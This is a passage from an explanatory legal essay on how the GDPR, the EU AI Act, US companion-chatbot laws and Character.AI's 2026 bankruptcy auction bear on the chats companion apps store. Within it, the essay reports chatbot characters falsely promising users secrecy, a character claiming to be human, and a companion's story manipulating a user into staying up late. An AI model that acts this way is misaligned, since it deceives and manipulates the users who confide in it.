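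Entry 1 is harder to store lawfully. The GDPR doesn't apply to "purely personal or household" activity, so Nora may confide in Vey without becoming responsible for Beth's data. But the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such activity, according to its introductory text. Beth's relapse is almost certainly health data, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that a web page's mention of a colleague's injured foot was health data. Nora can't give explicit consent for her sister, and no other exception clearly fits. On a strict reading, the company can't lawfully store entry 1 at all.

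The company's best reply is that it only holds the data on Nora's behalf, as an email provider holds her messages. This is plausible for a chat log she chose to keep, but less so for entry 1, because the company's software extracted that sentence, worded it and determined when to use it. A court might still look for a milder reading, since the strict one would make it hard to run any service where people write about their families.

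Beth has her own rights of access and erasure, but the company can withhold some data from her to protect Nora. The company would normally also have to tell Beth that it holds her data, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as it might if the app has only her first name.

The GDPR still applies to the story about Nell if a reader could recognize Beth despite the new names. Even a wholly invented story is linked to Nora's account, and a romantic scene may reveal something about her sexuality. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. If Bess goes to hospital in the story and the app stores "Nora's sister is in hospital", it has recorded something false about a real family. The app should label entries from stories as fiction.

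These rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. The EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so the GDPR would still cover all three cases.

### The AI Act on manipulation and disclosure

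The EU's AI Act regulates what Vey does more than what he remembers. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation.

This is a much higher bar than the three questions a developer can ask about a single reply. Vey's unfinished story about the ferry would count as manipulative under those questions, but one late night is hardly significant harm, though months of lost sleep might be. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, but a lawyer could argue that an isolated life counts as a social situation.

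The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to conclusions drawn from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they don't cover entry 12. They could apply if Nora spoke to Vey aloud and the app analyzed her tone.

Article 50, which took effect in August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Fictional characters complicate this because they may claim to be human. When Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on Character.AI in November 2026 whether they were human, one playing Oscar Wilde answered, "I am quite human, I assure you". Few people would believe him, but an invented character who answered yes is more likely to mislead, so the app should give the notice itself.

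### Italy's case against Replika

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has applied the GDPR to a companion app. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop using Italian users' data, citing risks to children. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million on three grounds:

- Luka had not identified a lawful ground for its uses of personal data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
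- It had no way to check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors.

The authority also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

The findings describe the service as it was in early 2023, and the authority could reach them without deciding whether any particular memory was acceptable. But the first ground affects every entry a companion stores, because a company that can't name its legal basis for keeping Nora's conversations can't justify keeping conclusions drawn from them either.

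### What American companion laws leave out

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a published procedure for handling talk of suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that they should take a break and that the character isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

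New York's law took effect in November 2025. It also requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicide and self-harm, and it extends to all users the reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

New York's definition of a companion covers systems that simulate a human relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. But the duties attached to that definition don't limit what the system retains. An app could store all three hard cases forever, reuse them at any time, and still comply by showing the required notices and handling crises properly.

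| Law | Entry 12, the inferred depression | Entry 1, Beth's relapse | The story about Nell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Health data, usually needing Nora's explicit consent | Health data about Beth, for whom Nora can't consent | Covered if linked to Nora or if Beth is recognizable |
| AI Act | No limit on storing it, but a ban on using it for seriously harmful manipulation | The same | The app must disclose that Vey is an AI unless this is obvious |
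| California's SB 243 | No limit on storing it | No limit on storing it | Safety duties still apply |
| New York's law | No limit on storing it | No limit on storing it | Safety duties still apply |

SB 243 exempts some video game characters, but only if they talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, so Vey wouldn't qualify.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has asked about memory more directly. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement, test for harm, and use or share personal information from conversations. Such an inquiry gathers information but sets no rule for any of the three cases. The FTC can also take action against a company that deceives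 consumers, for example by promising to keep their chats secret and then selling them.

General state privacy laws fill part of the gap, depending on where people live. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, so it would cover entry 12. The act also requires consent to collect health data unless the person described by the data has asked for a service that needs it. Beth didn't ask for the service, so if she lived in Washington and were identifiable, the act would seem to require her own consent.

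### How Character.AI's chats came up for sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy has tested how well these protections work when a company needs money. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11, a procedure in which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its debts. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell or license all or most of its assets.

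A coalition of 40 attorneys general responded within days by calling for protections for users in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Their notice cited a test by two consumer groups. Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026) recounts that a character posing as a therapist promised the testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Vey made Nora the same promise when he told her that her secret would stay in the wheelhouse.

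The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, found a similar conflict between the characters' promises and the company's policy. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the chatbot told users it would share nothing without their permission. But the privacy policy, which the office called "ambiguous", allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The company had updated the policy on July 1, when it was already trying to sell its assets.

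The date matters because the US Bankruptcy Code limits the sale of customers' personal information. The limit applies if a company has told customers that it won't transfer their information to outsiders and that policy is in effect on the day it files for bankruptcy. The sale must then be consistent with the policy, or the court must approve it after an independent expert, the consumer privacy ombudsman, has been appointed. A company that loosens its policy three months before filing may therefore weaken this protection. The Trustee's office asked Character.AI to document its earlier policies and how it told users about the changes.

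On November 18, Oregon's attorney general announced that the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman for the case, Nguyen reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert. She must report to the court on privacy problems and possible protections before any assets are sold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general.

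### The objection by 42 attorneys general

By then Character.AI had an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which it selected on November 14, a day after the firm was formed. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Rijo (2026) examines the signed contract in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract contained statements by Character.AI about user consent, age checks and minors, but they expired when the sale closed. It also required a court order that moved the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

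Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 23 to the sale, which covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists what came with each chat: the user's profile, IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. That score is a particularly sensitive inferred entry because users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

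The attorneys general argued that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and that it could pass the data on without telling anyone. They pointed out that the company had told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," and that federal law forbids companies to share personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. They wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale and to attach conditions that protect users.

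Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, also quotes the filing's demand that the platform not be transferred without the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion chatbot laws. Those safeguards would help future users. The companion laws of California and New York put no conditions on the sale of memories, so the attorneys general had to rely on other laws for the stored chats.

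Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow the old policy, but could change its practices if users consented. The attorneys general based their opposing view on the contract, which contained no such duty. This disagreement is a reason for the court to write the duty into its order, so that users don't have to sue to find out whether it applies.

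According to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder on November 24, after Character.AI disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. The decision let the auction go ahead but did not approve the sale.

### What would move to the buyer

The auction took place in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million. The News International puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won a separate license to some of the company's technology.

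| Asset | Destination if the court approves |
|---|---|
| Website, mobile apps, brand and AI models | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories | Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts of under-18 users and their associated data | Not transferred to Smirks and Pangs |
| License to certain intellectual property | Disney, for $20 million, without the app or the chat histories |

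The exclusion of minors meets part of the states' objection, but who it covers depends on what "under-18 users" means. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Someone who confided in a character at 17 that year may now be 18 or 19, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether their earlier chats would go to the buyer. The states wanted to exclude chats written when a user was a minor, which would cover more than the chats of users who are still under 18. The exclusion would also miss a teenager who gave a false age, unless the company had detected it. And if an adult told a character about her young son's troubles, that information would go to the buyer with her account.

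Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It argues that Smirks and Pangs will run the platform and that the data must move so that users can keep their characters and conversations. This is a fair point, because many companion users fear losing a character more than they fear the company. In terms of contextual integrity, a transfer that lets Vey keep talking to Nora is also much closer to her original purpose than a sale to an advertiser, but only while the buyer uses the chats for that purpose. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but doesn't mention any binding limit on reuse or resale.

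The bankruptcy court will consider both deals on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company hopes to complete them around December 31. If Smirks and Pangs does not complete its purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

Saubestre argues that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. A companion app also needs an option for users who refuse, because they shouldn't lose their characters without warning. Before closing, the old company could offer each user three options: move everything, move the character without the user profile, or download the conversations and delete them. Nora might well move Vey but not what she said about her husband. Users who don't answer are harder to handle, because deleting their data would destroy characters that some of them care about, while moving it would treat silence as consent. The court could let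 the buyer keep their data locked for a few months to give them time to log in and decide.
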